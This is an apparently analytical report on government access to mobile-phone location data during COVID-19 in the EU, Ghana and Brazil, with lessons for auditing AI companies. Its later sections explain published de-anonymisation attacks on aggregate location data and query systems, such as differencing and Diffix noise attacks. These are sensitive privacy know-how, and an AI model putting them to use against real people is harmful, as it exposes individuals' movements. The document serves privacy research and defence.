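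Before the regular transfers, the JRC ran a "reasonability test" on sample data from each operator to check that the tables contained aggregates in the agreed form and that the risk of re-identification was reasonably low. Two peer reviewers asked how it had done this, and one wondered how anyone could judge that risk without the original records. The published article gives the test's purpose but not its method. A recipient can spot a row that describes a single phone, but would find it much harder to tell whether six trips came from six people or from one. The test would therefore have been more convincing if an independent inspector had also examined the operators' processing.

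The article is also vague about the "legitimate business interests" that the JRC promised to respect, and one reviewer asked what they were. They probably included keeping rivals from learning where an operator's customers live or how many foreign visitors use its network, which detailed counts could reveal. Some operators also sell statistics of this kind. Coarser regions and relative figures reduced these risks, and Vespe and colleagues cite both commercial sensitivity and privacy as reasons for using them.

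Commercial protection of this kind would often defeat the purpose of an audit. Health officials could learn a lot from knowing that travel had fallen by 30%, but an auditor who knew only that successful requests for help with cyberattacks had fallen by 30% couldn't tell whether there had been 7 or 7,000. The competing operators also had to trust the JRC with their separate matrices. Cryptographic methods can combine rivals' figures without showing any one company's figures to the others or to a central body, but the project didn't use them.

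The JRC also consulted the operators and the GSMA before publishing its scientific results or announcing them to the public. Vespe and colleagues say the aim was to make clear that the project used only anonymous aggregates, and to protect the reputations of the Commission and the operators. They don't mention a veto, but the operators were volunteers who could presumably have stopped sending data, so the JRC had a practical reason to keep them happy.

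This was a reasonable arrangement for a study of travel, since few findings about commuters would embarrass a phone company. An audit of an AI company can embarrass it even when everyone has behaved properly, and sometimes it should. Letting the company read a draft would still be sensible, because it may find a factual error or notice that a table discloses a customer's secrets. The auditor would need to set a deadline for comments, keep the final decision on what to publish, and record any changes made at the company's request, so that readers could tell whether a mild report reflected good conduct or lobbying by the company.

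Outside researchers had little chance to check the work. The JRC published the boundaries of its mobility functional areas, but anyone who wanted the original matrices had to negotiate with each operator. Vespe and colleagues wanted future projects to release more so that others could reproduce the findings. The Vodafone reviewer objected that publication could harm operators commercially and wanted industry to have a say in what was published. The former Telefónica researcher asked why human rights organisations, for example, couldn't also act as trusted intermediaries.

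### The supervisor's advice and the critics

The Commission consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions use personal data. In March 2020 the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, broadly supported the plan. In *Suivi de la propagation de la COVID-19*, Wiewiórowski (2020) wrote that properly anonymised data fall outside data protection law, but warned that removing phone numbers and device identifiers wouldn't be enough. He said the Commission should define exactly which data it wanted, tell the public, and preferably restrict access to authorised experts in spatial epidemiology, data protection and data science. He also said it should consult him again if its plans changed.

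Most of the legal protections no longer applied if the anonymisation worked, because there were no personal data left to protect. But if it failed, the Commission would have been holding personal data in a system it had justified on the assumption that it held none.

No single authority oversaw the whole process. In May 2020 Romania's ombudsman asked the supervisor about data from Vodafone Romania. Wiewiórowski (2020) replied in September, in *Your letters of 25 and 27 May 2020*, that the supervisor was still assessing how the Commission had followed the March advice. He added that the supervisor had no power over the operators, which were the responsibility of national authorities. The supervisor could examine the data the Commission received, but a national authority would have had to check how the operator had produced it.

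Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, doubted that the data would be useful. Privacy International's *EU asks telecoms giants to share mobile data to predict virus spread* reports the objection that millions of the people concerned were locked down at home. The JRC's results partly support this. In France, mobility helped explain the early spread of the virus but lost most of its explanatory power after the lockdown began. The valuable figures turned out to be those from February and early March, which the Commission had only because operators had kept enough history to reconstruct them. An AI company that deletes its logs after 30 days might not be able to reconstruct earlier usage in this way.

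It is also unclear how much the data influenced policy. Benjamins says Spain's health ministry used the project's mobility analysis early in the pandemic, and that several countries were testing or using a second tool, which simulated infections. The Commission recommended using mobility data in its strategy for the winter of 2020. Reviewers asked Vespe and colleagues which decisions the findings had changed, but the final article offers few concrete examples.

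Wiewiórowski's other worry was that emergency measures tend to outlive the emergency. He had welcomed a promise to delete the data as soon as the emergency was over. The Commission and the operators closed the project on 30 June 2022 because officials had largely stopped using the tools. GSMA announced the closure in an update but did not say what had happened to the stored matrices.

### From a voluntary scheme to legal powers

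Vespe and colleagues concluded that Europe should agree on standards and procedures before the next crisis. The EU has since given public bodies some legal power to demand data, so they need not rely entirely on companies' goodwill. This power comes mainly from Chapter V of the Data Act, which covers business-to-government data sharing and has applied since 12 September 2025. Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* explains that a public body can request data to deal with a public emergency or, if it has an "exceptional need", to carry out another task in the public interest.

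Under the second route, which sounds closer to an audit, the Act lets a public body obtain only non-personal data that it needs for a specific task set by law and can't get by other means. That could cover a table of movements, but normally not a log of conversations. Chapter V also excludes the investigation of criminal and administrative offences, so a regulator that suspects an AI company of breaking the law needs other powers.

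Even this limited route may disappear. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that would confine Chapter V to public emergencies. In answers to member states published by the Council of the EU, the Commission called the non-emergency route uncertain and said deleting it would simplify things. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the mechanism could become ineffective outside crises while "emergency" could still be interpreted broadly. This criticism is fair, because a government that can get data only in an emergency has a reason to declare one and will have less practice with the data when a real emergency comes.

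The EU's institutions were still divided on this in mid-2026. A 29 May compromise text among member states narrowed companies' duties, according to Tar's *EU Data Act overhaul narrows data requests, clarifies GDPR oversight* (2026). In June, a draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) proposed keeping access outside emergencies, with safeguards. Member states settled their joint position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) summed it up as more protection for trade secrets and less for personal data. Both routes remain law until Parliament and the member states agree on a final text.

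Official statistics have a separate legal basis. A 2024 amendment to the EU's regulation on European statistics lets national statistics offices and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, request privately held data that they need for European statistics, even when there is no emergency. It took effect that December. The amendment could turn a project like the one in 2020 into a routine source of movement data. A statistics office might also ask an AI company how many people use its models at work. But Jansen and colleagues stress that statistics offices keep the public's trust by using such data only for statistics and never for law enforcement, so the office couldn't pass the company's data to a regulator that was preparing a fine.

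## Telecom regulators as gatekeepers: the World Bank programme, Ghana and Brazil

The operators in the Commission's project could decide for themselves whether to take part. In much of the world, an operator also needs its government's permission to share statistics, which often involves the telecom regulator that licenses it. The World Bank learned how much this matters in 2020, when it tried to obtain mobility statistics to help developing countries respond to COVID-19. It considered 41 countries, 28 of them in Africa, and a year later it had working projects in nine.

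### Why most of the projects never started

The Bank's team ruled out four countries after considering local sensitivities and pursued access in the other 37. Within seven months, operators in 16 countries had agreed to provide aggregates, but only five of those countries' projects had government approval. Four more started by the end of the first year. In three of the remaining seven countries, presidential elections in 2020 were an obstacle, because even aggregate data on people's movements can be sensitive during a campaign. The team was still negotiating with the governments of another three, and in the last country the data cost too much.

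Government approval was the main obstacle in almost half of the 37 countries. Privacy laws varied by country, and the team had to work through them one at a time. It also needed political clearance, even where the project complied with the law or no relevant law existed yet. Some officials felt that researchers who went straight to an operator were going behind their backs. Others worried about how outsiders would interpret the figures.

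In almost 20% of the countries, the team couldn't get a data holder to sign an agreement. The contracts were long, and operators that were giving data away didn't want to pay lawyers to review them. Sometimes an operator already had an exclusive contract with another organisation. In one African country, an organisation supporting the health ministry had such a contract, which kept development agencies from using the same statistics.

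The team concluded that a project like this can take six months to a year to set up, even in a crisis. The first country to produce results was an exception because its operator had already worked with the researchers on a model of a cholera outbreak, so the contract and the trust were in place. An AI regulator that waited for a serious incident before negotiating access to a company's logs could expect similar delays, and the company might delete the logs in the meantime.

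### Three routes to the data

The most direct route was an agreement with an operator. Four of the nine successful projects came through the headquarters of two multinational operators, each of which gave access to two countries. One contract with a head office saved a lot of negotiation, but the local subsidiary and the national government still had to agree. Vodafone's central agreement, for example, covered four countries, but projects did not go ahead in all of them. Two other projects began with a local operator, which was much faster but gave access to only one country at a time.

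The team could also go through a third party, such as a university, company or charity that already processed an operator's data. Only one project got its data this way, although third parties helped in five others. Third parties could save months of work because they had already set up the computers and produced the statistics, but the operator usually still had to give separate permission.

In the last two countries, the team went through the regulator, which combined data from several operators. This made the statistics more representative, since one operator's customers may be richer or more urban than the population. But if the regulator had no system for receiving the data, it first had to buy and install one.

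Where the team worked directly with an operator, it tried to leave the raw records on the operator's computers. In the country with the cholera agreement, researchers wrote a program and packed it into a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run on another computer. The operator's technical staff ran it on their own machines and returned the totals. Elsewhere, researchers ran the program themselves through remote access to the operator's server.

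A container does much of what OPAL was meant to do without a permanent platform, but it depends on the operator's staff having time to fix errors. The team could reuse its code across countries because call detail records are much the same everywhere.

The project's technical team deleted every count based on 15 or fewer SIM cards and marked it as missing before anyone else used the figures. Because the threshold applied to SIM cards rather than people, a count of eight people with two cards each would pass, while one for a village where 30 people share ten phones would be deleted. In one country, a third party added differential privacy. Government agencies could see the remaining aggregates on a dashboard, which local experts checked for anything that might harm a particular group. The public saw only the finished analyses.

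The dashboards compared each day with the average for the same weekday between 1 February and 15 March 2020. Suppose a district normally has 2,000 arrivals on a Tuesday, and one Tuesday in April it has 1,700. The change is −300, or −15%. A z-score then shows whether such a change is unusual:

z = (today's count − average count) / standard deviation

If the standard deviation, which measures how much Tuesdays normally vary, is 100, then z is −3 and chance is an unlikely explanation. But the baseline period contained only six Tuesdays, which is a small sample for deciding what is normal.

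### When the regulator collects the records

Besides approving or blocking a project, a regulator can set and enforce the rules for agreements between operators and researchers. It can also use its authority to get reluctant companies to negotiate. If it collects the data itself, the raw records may no longer stay with the operator.

In The Gambia, for example, the regulator, PURA, already received data from operators' systems to monitor call quality. In early 2020 it was studying migration with the World Bank and the national statistics office, and when the pandemic came they redirected the project to COVID-19. PURA extended its existing data feed instead of building a new one, so the operators had little extra work. Two of the country's four main operators agreed to provide call detail records. These covered about 1.75 million subscribers, or roughly 70% of the market, and came to nearly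 19 million records a day.

The operators first replaced identifying numbers with hashes, which are codes computed from the original numbers that can't be directly reversed. PURA stored the coded records on a dedicated server, where a few researchers and administrators could log in remotely to compute aggregates. The wider research team saw only the aggregates, which showed people leaving the capital region for the countryside during the lockdown.

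Hashing alone is fairly weak protection. The same phone number always produces the same code, so unless the operators have added a secret key, someone who knows the formula can try every possible number and look for matches. The hashed records also showed where each phone had been over three months, which left them open to re-identification. The Gambians whose records PURA held therefore relied on its security as well as their operator's.

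An AI regulator with its own copy of the logs could test a company's figures in ways that an outsider who can only submit queries can't. But it would also hold millions of people's private conversations, and a government that wanted to read some of them could ask the regulator for them.

### Two ways to use phone data in Ghana

Ghana tried both approaches at once. The Ghana Statistical Service, Vodafone Ghana and Flowminder had worked together since early 2019, with funding from the Vodafone Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Li, Bowers and colleagues (2021), who were employees of Flowminder and the statistical service, describe the project in *Analysis of call detail records to inform the COVID-19 response in Ghana*. Flowminder's analysts connected securely to computers on Vodafone's premises, and only aggregated data left the building. The partners had consulted the country's Data Protection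 Commission and presented the project to the press before the pandemic began.

A week after Ghana detected its first COVID-19 cases in March 2020, the statistical service offered mobility figures to the government. The Ministry of Health asked whether it could use the data to track individual phone numbers. The government was then trying to trace the contacts of 20,000 passengers who had flown in before the borders closed. The statistical service explained that the data contained no phone numbers and that the partners' agreement prohibited using individual-level data. After that, the ministry showed only limited interest in the data.

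The statistical service and Flowminder went ahead anyway and published their first report on 3 April, four days after a lockdown began in parts of the country. Health officials later noticed that a spike in travel between Greater Accra and the Oti region preceded several outbreaks in Oti, which previously had no cases. The ministry also became more supportive of the project once it saw that the reports could show whether people were obeying the restrictions. Li and colleagues don't think the reports immediately changed any policy, but the government invited a senior member of the statistical service to join its COVID-19 committee.

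The agreement gave the statistical service a firm basis for refusing the ministry's request. However, it bound only the project's partners, and the government had another way to get the records.

On 23 March President Nana Akufo-Addo issued an order, E.I. 63, under a law that lets the president demand user information for law enforcement or national security. Its purpose was to trace the contacts of people who had, or might have, a disease such as COVID-19, and to identify the places they had visited. The Government of Ghana's *Emergency Communications System Instrument, 2020* (2020) required operators to supply all caller and called numbers, codes identifying phones and their locations, roaming files, and merchant codes, which identify businesses that accept mobile money (phone-based payments).

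| | Vodafone and Flowminder project | E.I. 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | agreement between the partners | presidential order |
| Operators | Vodafone Ghana | all |
| Raw records | stayed on Vodafone's premises | location logs had to go to the regulator's platform |
| What the state received | totals by region and district | phone numbers, device codes and locations |
| Tracing individuals | prohibited | the stated purpose |

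E.I. 63 applied to every subscriber, not just those who might have caught the virus. It had no expiry date, did not require any data to be deleted, and covered emergencies of any kind. It also provided for permanent central registers of the country's SIM cards and devices.

The location logs were to go to the Common Platform of the telecom regulator, the National Communications Authority (NCA). A private contractor, Kelni GVG, managed the platform, which had been controversial for years. In June 2018 Ghana's Chamber of Telecommunications warned that it could record or tap calls, according to Global Voices. E.I. 63 didn't require the content of calls, but people who already distrusted the platform had little reason to welcome sending it more data.

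### The case against E.I. 63

Francis Kwarteng Arthur, a lawyer with phone numbers on both the Vodafone and MTN networks, sued the two operators, Kelni GVG, the NCA and the attorney general. The suit challenged Vodafone's part in a scheme that undermined its customers' privacy, while the company was hosting a project designed to protect that privacy. Vodafone argued that it had to comply with the law. MTN said it had worked with the NCA on ways to comply without endangering its subscribers' privacy.

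The High Court ruled on 22 July 2021, and the government won on most points. The Ghana Court of Appeal's *Francis Kwarteng Arthur vrs Ghana Telecom Co. Ltd* (2023) quotes the main findings. The judge held that E.I. 63 was lawful and that the state could collect personal information it needed for contact tracing. She refused to quash the whole order, but she struck out the demand for merchant codes and other mobile money details because it was disproportionate to the order's purpose. Asaase Radio reported that she also removed data on customers roaming abroad.

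Arthur won damages for a privacy violation that began with an email of 27 March 2020, in which Kelni GVG asked the operators for mobile money details with unhashed (unscrambled) identifiers. The judge awarded him 20,000 cedis each from Kelni GVG and the NCA, and 10,000 from Vodafone. According to MyJoyOnline (2021), she also ordered all subscribers' mobile money details to be removed from government records within 14 days, under the NCA's supervision. An independent inspector would have been a better supervisor, since the judge had just held the NCA liable for the same breach.

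The NCA could still collect what it needed for contact tracing, but some reports made the restriction sound broader than it was. MFWA, a West African media freedom group, wrote that the court had ordered the NCA to stop collecting subscribers' personal information.

The NCA appealed against the damages, arguing that Arthur hadn't asked for any or shown that he had suffered a loss. In February 2023 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument, holding that a court may award damages once it has found a violation of rights. But it overturned the High Court's order to amend E.I. 63 within twelve months. It held that judges could strike out part of the instrument but couldn't make the president write a new one.

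The case shows the value and limits of judicial review. The judge reviewed the order item by item and removed data that contact tracers didn't need. But almost 16 months had passed since Kelni GVG's email, so she could only order a clean-up for mobile money users.

### A faster court in Brazil

On 17 April 2020 Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, issued a provisional measure, a decree with the force of law that took effect immediately. Presidência da República's *Medida Provisória nº 954, de 17 de abril de 2020* (2020) required fixed-line and mobile operators to give the national statistics institute, IBGE, the names, phone numbers and addresses of all their customers. IBGE wanted to interview people by phone about the economic effects of the pandemic because visiting them had become unsafe, according to Global Data Review's *Covid-19*. The courts intervened within a week of the measure.

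It isn't clear how many people this would have affected. Global Data Review gives up to 226 million residents, but that is more than Brazil's population, so the figure probably counts phone lines. Internet Policy Review's *A new milestone for data protection in Brazil* mentions more than 140 million mobile users.

The measure demanded far less data about each person than E.I. 63 did, and on paper it had much better safeguards. IBGE could use the data only for survey interviews and couldn't share it with other public bodies or companies. Nobody could use it as evidence in court or in tax proceedings. IBGE had to delete the data after the emergency but could keep using it for 30 more days to finish its statistics. IBGE also had to consult the telecom regulator, Anatel, about the procedure for handing over the data, but Anatel had no power to refuse.

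Despite these safeguards, the measure was challenged in four lawsuits, including ADI 6387, brought by the Brazilian Bar Association. On 24 April Justice Rosa Weber suspended the measure and told IBGE not to request the data, as the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2020) noted in a submission to the court. The measure had given IBGE three days to settle the procedure and the operators another seven to deliver the data, so Weber acted at about the time the first lists were due. The full Supreme Court upheld the suspension by ten votes to one on 7 May, the date given in Global Freedom of Expression's *Conseil Fédéral de l’Ordre des Avocats Brésiliens c. le Président Bolsonaro* (2021).

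The justices accepted that an emergency calls for exceptional measures, but not that it permits an indiscriminate transfer of personal data, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Government thwarted in attempt to advance measure threatening the right to privacy* (2020). The plaintiffs had also argued that a household survey wasn't urgent. Another problem was that Brazil had no general data protection law in force. Congress had passed one in 2018, but the government had postponed it, according to Zanatta and Rielli's *Please do not share*. The measure required IBGE to publish a privacy impact report under that law, but let it collect the data first.

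The Ghanaian court left most of an order to track people's movements in place, while the Brazilian court blocked a seemingly less intrusive request for a list of names and addresses. The courts were applying different constitutions, which limits the comparison, but the Ghanaian government could at least explain why contact tracers needed phone numbers and locations. IBGE's request was harder to justify because household surveys interview only a sample of the population. IBGE could have asked for a random selection of numbers, or had the operators ask customers whether they were willing to take part.

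IBGE could not have used aggregates because its staff needed to talk to individual people. The Brazilian case suggests that anyone who needs individual records should ask for as few as possible and have safeguards in place before receiving them.

### Which partnerships lasted

During the pandemic, operators, governments and international organisations used mobility data from more than 40 countries, but few institutions adopted the practice permanently, according to *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026). The report, written for the GSMA, draws on more than 70 humanitarian projects and more than 25 consultations.

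Money was one reason. *Mobile Big Data in the fight against COVID-19* (Benjamins, Vos and Verhulst, 2022) reviewed 14 papers on pandemic projects around the world and found that operators had provided almost all of the data for free, which it called unsustainable for a continuing service. Benjamins worked for Telefónica and Vos for the GSMA, so both had an interest in operators being paid, but the World Bank's team ran into the same problem. Development agencies were used to getting data for free, while operators saw it as a commercial asset that cost money to process and protect. The team suggested that operators provide data for free in sudden emergencies and at a reduced price otherwise.

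Colquhoun and colleagues chose three successful partnerships as case studies, involving Telefónica in Chile, Globe in the Philippines, and Telecel (formerly Vodafone Ghana) in Ghana. The statistical service and Flowminder also contributed to the case studies, so all three partners from the 2019 project have stayed involved in this kind of work through a pandemic and a change in the operator's ownership.

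According to Colquhoun and colleagues, partnerships work best when everyone knows who may authorise what, little data leaves the operator, and a trusted institution has a defined role. They also recommend building systems with more than one use, and the pandemic projects strongly support this advice. The quickest projects had begun as studies of cholera, transport, migration or official statistics, and their staff already knew the data when COVID-19 arrived. A system used only in emergencies needs new money, and often new staff, each time.

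The advice to keep data with the operator needs a little more caution. The GSMA represents operators, and Lozano works for Data-Pop Alliance, which helps run such projects, so both organisations benefit from an approach that leaves operators in control. Case studies of successful partnerships also can't show how many others followed the same advice and failed. The World Bank's figures include the failures, and good design often seems not to have been enough. A project could keep every record on the operator's premises and still stall because a ministry wouldn't approve it before an election.

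## How aggregate location data and query systems have leaked

Operators in Senegal, Europe and Ghana protected their subscribers mainly by releasing totals instead of individual records. Since 2017, computer scientists have shown that an attacker can sometimes work back from such totals to a single person, though they disagree about how often this would succeed outside a laboratory.

It is much easier to re-identify people from raw location records. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) found that four places and times single out 95% of people in 15 months of hourly locations, accurate to the nearest antenna. The share varies between places, and *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen. *The risk of re-identification remains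 high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that the risk falls only slowly as the number of people grows.

These results all depend on having each person's location points linked in one record. A table of hourly counts removes those links. It may show 40 phones at a tower at nine o'clock and 38 at ten, but not which phones were there both times.

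### Rebuilding paths from published counts

In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to recover individual paths using only the number of people at each cell tower in every half-hour. They computed these counts from two datasets for a Chinese city with more than 8,000 towers, one covering 100,000 customers of a mobile operator for a week and the other covering 15,500 users of an app for two weeks.

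Their program assumes that people mostly stay put between midnight and six, so it matches each person at a tower with someone at the same tower, or the nearest one, half an hour later. During the day it assumes that people keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. It predicts where each person will be next, then assigns people to the published counts to minimize the total distance between predicted and assigned locations. Finally, it joins one day's paths to the next day's by pairing those that visit the same towers about equally often.

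The program placed the operator's customers correctly 73% of the time and the app's users 91% of the time. The recovered paths had no names, but the two most visited places were enough to tell over 95% of them apart, so anyone who knew where a person lived and worked could probably pick out that person's path. Replacing towers with districts of about 100 towers made the paths easier to recover, presumably because people change district less often, but harder to tell apart. The two most visited places then distinguished 62% of them.

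The test conditions favoured the attacker. The counts were exact and covered the same people throughout, and none were removed for being small. With 100,000 people spread over 8,000 towers, the average count was about 12, so the World Bank team's rule of deleting counts of 15 or fewer would have removed much of the table. Xu and colleagues also filled gaps in the records by drawing straight lines between known locations, which is the kind of movement their program predicts. In their own test of scale, accuracy was only about 50% for 100,000 users, which is hard to reconcile with the 73%.

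D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues rebuilt the attack in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2024) and ran it on public data. It recovered at most 41% of points for a few dozen people in Beijing. An improved version reached 54% there and 32% for taxis in Porto. They concluded that the leak is real but that the original figures overstated it. But their datasets were tiny and needed heavy editing, so 54% isn't a reliable estimate for an operator with millions of customers either.

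### Finding out whether someone is in the data

An attacker may only want to know whether a particular person was counted in a total. If the total describes the movements of Alzheimer's patients, learning that someone was counted reveals their diagnosis.

Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested this with the 10,000 most active Oyster cards, which Londoners use to pay for public transport. They counted how many cards from a group passed through each station every hour. They trained a classifier on totals from groups with and without a target person, then tested it on new groups. The table gives average scores for the best classifier in each case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

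| What the attacker knows | Groups of 100 | Groups of 1,000 | Groups of 9,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual movements of 1,100 people, including the target | 0.83 | near 0.5 | not tested |
| Past totals for the same groups, and whether the target was in them | above 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Past totals for other groups, and whether the target was in them | 0.78 | near 0.5 | slightly above 0.5 |

Larger groups gave good protection unless the attacker had past totals for the same groups. With those totals, the attacker could detect a commuter even in a group of 9,500 people, because commuters have regular habits. The attack worked less well on San Francisco taxis, whose movements are less regular.

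The high scores depend on knowledge that few attackers would have. In *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, Guan, Guépin and colleagues (2024) point out that the attacker would need hundreds of past totals labelled to show whether they included the target, and that nobody has a reason to publish such labels. Their own attack needs no auxiliary data.

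Pyrgelis and colleagues also tried adding differentially private noise to the totals. This generally prevented the attack but made the totals noticeably less useful. An attacker who trained the classifier on equally noisy totals could still undo up to 83% of the protection.

### Two permitted counts and one subscriber

In their research review *Anonymization*, Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024) consider query systems harder to protect than published tables, because an attacker can choose which statistics to request, including odd combinations that no statistician would publish.

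In an invented example, an operator answers any query that counts at least 20 subscribers. An analyst knows that a neighbour, Marta, is the only subscriber who spends her nights in the village of Elm and her working days at the port. The analyst asks how many subscribers were near the cancer clinic on Tuesday morning and gets 64. The analyst then repeats the query, excluding anyone who sleeps in Elm and works at the port, and gets 63. Both counts are well above the threshold, but the difference between them shows that Marta was near the clinic.

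Now suppose the operator adds fresh Laplace noise with a scale of 2 to every answer, which uses an epsilon of 0.5 each time. The difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of 4, which hides a gap of 1. But the analyst can ask both questions 100 times and average the differences. This divides the standard deviation by the square root of 100, reducing it from 4 to 0.4, so the gap becomes visible.

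The next table shows how often the analyst is right about whether Marta was there. The analyst starts with even odds and concludes she was there if the average difference exceeds 0.5.

| Operator's protection | Questions asked | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 20, exact answers | 2 | 100% |
| Threshold and a cap of 10 questions, exact answers | 2 | 100% |
| Threshold and noise, no cap | 200 | 89% |
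| Threshold, noise and a cap of 10 questions | 10 | 61% |
| Threshold, noise and a privacy budget of 1 | 2 | 56% |

Limiting the number of queries an analyst can make is useless if the system returns exact answers, because a differencing attack needs only two queries. The limit works fairly well if the system also adds noise to its answers, unless the analyst can get around it by using several accounts or pooling queries with colleagues.

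The privacy budget of 1 covers one pair of questions. The operator could spread it over 200 questions, at an epsilon of 0.005 each, but the noise in each answer would then have a scale of 200. Even after averaging the 100 pairs, the standard deviation would be 40, ten times that of the single pair. Asking more questions therefore doesn't help the analyst, because the noise grows faster than averaging can reduce it.

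A record of queries lets the operator spot the suspicious pair, suspend the account and investigate, though it doesn't change any answer. Automatically checking each new question against all the earlier ones is harder. The review cites proofs that some versions of this problem are computationally intractable and that a refusal can itself leak information. If the system blocked the second question only when the two answers differed by one, the analyst could infer from the refusal that Marta had been near the clinic.

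The review describes a study of 35 online query systems for US states' public health data, which found nine of them vulnerable to differencing attacks.

### Noise that gave the answer away

Researchers affiliated with the company Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems designed a query system, Diffix, to resist both subtraction and averaging attacks without a privacy budget. Analysts could ask as many questions as they liked and got fairly accurate answers. Aircloak listed Telefónica among the firms it worked with.

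*Diffix-Birch* (Francis et al., 2018) explains how the noise was supposed to achieve this. For each condition in a question, such as "sleeps in Elm", Diffix adds noise that stays the same whenever the condition appears, so repeating a question yields nothing new. It also adds noise that depends on exactly which people the question selects, to blur the difference between the answers to two similar questions.

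Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018) showed in *When the Signal is in the Noise* that the group-dependent noise can itself leak information. If Marta wasn't near the clinic, the two questions about her select the same people, and most of the noise cancels out when the analyst subtracts one answer from the other. If she was there, the groups differ by one person and much less of the noise cancels. The analyst can therefore infer whether she was there from how widely the differences scatter, without having to detect the gap of 1. To collect enough differences, the analyst repeats the questions with added conditions that don't change who is counted, such as leaving out 15-year-olds from a count of people aged 23.

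They tested a refined version of the attack on synthetic phone records for 2 million people. Given six facts about a person's phone use at particular places and times, it correctly inferred another such fact 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack took a median of 304 questions per person across their datasets. Another version needed at most 32, few enough to fit under many query caps, but it could target only 55% of people.

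Diffix's designers acknowledged the original attack but replied that the datasets they had analysed rarely met its assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the refined version, which checks that the assumptions hold before making a guess. But they tested it on their own reconstruction of the published design. On a live system, staff might have noticed 300 unusual queries about one person.

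Designing such an attack used to take experts months. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, Cully and Houssiau, 2022) automated the work with a program that tries sets of questions, keeps and varies the most revealing ones, and trains a classifier to combine the answers. Its attacks matched or beat the experts' attacks on Diffix and on TableBuilder, which the Australian Bureau of Statistics uses to answer questions about census data. *QueryCheetah* (2024) describes a search that is 18 times faster and found ways around defences added to Diffix after earlier attacks.

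The automated search assumes that the attacker can practise on a copy of the software, and openly published code such as OPAL's makes that easier. But the data holder can run the same search before opening the system. An AI company that offers query access to its logs could reasonably be required to run it and show the results to its privacy regulator.

### Google's mobility reports

In April 2020 Google began publishing its COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports with a formal privacy guarantee. The data came from people who had turned on Location History, a setting that is off by default. For each day and area, Google measured visits to types of places such as parks and grocery shops, average hours at home, and the number of people who spent more than an hour at work. It published only the percentage changes in these measures from a baseline in January and early February.

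*Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google protected its location data. Google added noise with a scale of about 4.5 to a county's count of visits, so 95% of counts fall within 14 of the true figure. It withheld figures for areas smaller than 3 square kilometres and for counts below 100, along with any percentage change that had a 5% or greater chance of being wrong by more than 10 points.

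Google could count a visit in its figures for a country, a region and a county, which use epsilons of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.22, or 0.44 in total. At each level, it counted at most four combinations of area and type of place per person per day, so visits use up to 1.76. The figures for home and work use up to 0.44 each, which brings the total to at most 2.64 per person per day.

An epsilon of 2.64 is fairly high. In the worst case, an attacker who started with even odds could become 93% sure whether a person's data for that day were included. The review by Gadotti and colleagues cites advice to keep epsilon below about 1.1.

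The guarantee also covers only one day of a person's data at a time. Over 30 days the epsilons add up to 79, which guarantees practically no privacy for a person's habits. If someone visits a park in the same county every day, each visit adds 1 to that day's count, too little to stand out from noise with a standard deviation of 6.4. Over 100 days the visits add 100 to the sum of the counts, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only to 64. An attacker who had the noisy counts and knew everybody else's visits would have a good chance of detecting the habit.

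In 2022 Google and its academic partners faced criticism over a similar distinction in a different dataset, which covered weekly trips by more than 300 million people. Bassolas and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical organization of urban mobility and its connection with city livability*, called its epsilon of 0.66 "very strong" and said an attacker's certainty could rise by at most 16 percentage points above a random guess. But the 0.66 applied to each route separately. Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, calculated that someone who made 70 different trips in a week could have a weekly epsilon of 46.2, and up to 52 times that over the year of data. One of the three researchers had made 32 different trips in a week, enough to make an attacker 95% certain he was in the dataset.

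Replying to this criticism, Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022) agreed that they should have been more specific about what the guarantee covered. They added that the areas were coarser than their critics had assumed, so some trips would have merged. They mainly objected that the calculation assumes an attacker who already knows everyone else's data, which they called unrealistic. They still considered the dataset anonymous for all practical purposes.

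### Who is asking, and what they know

Epsilon measures the worst case, so a system with a weak formal guarantee may still resist every realistic attack. According to the 2024 review, attacks on published totals often become much less effective once the totals cover more than a few thousand people, but under realistic assumptions they can still succeed against the most vulnerable individuals. A low average success rate may therefore not mean that someone with very unusual movements is safe.

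Some attackers know a lot about their targets. Marta's husband knows where she sleeps and works. A rival operator knows where its own customers go, and some of those customers carry a second SIM card from the company whose totals the rival is studying. Pyrgelis and colleagues had a telecom company in mind when they gave their attacker the movements of 1,100 people.

Vetting users and recording their queries, as OPAL did, therefore matters a lot in a query system. A vetted auditor of an AI company could get more exact answers than the public, as long as the auditor keeps them confidential. Anything the auditor publishes needs stronger protection, because nobody can control who reads it or what else those readers will learn later.

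### Harm to groups

A statistic can also hurt people without identifying any of them. Suppose a banned religious congregation meets at a warehouse every Friday evening, and hourly counts show about 300 phones nearby. Adding noise to the counts can hide whether a particular worshipper attended, but the police still learn where and when to make arrests.

Differential privacy does little to protect large groups. If it protects one person with an epsilon of 0.1, it protects a group of k people with an epsilon of 0.1 × k. A family of five gets 0.5, which is still useful, but a congregation of 300 gets 30, which is almost no protection. Adding enough noise to hide 300 people would also hide the crowds that a health ministry or transport planner needs to see.

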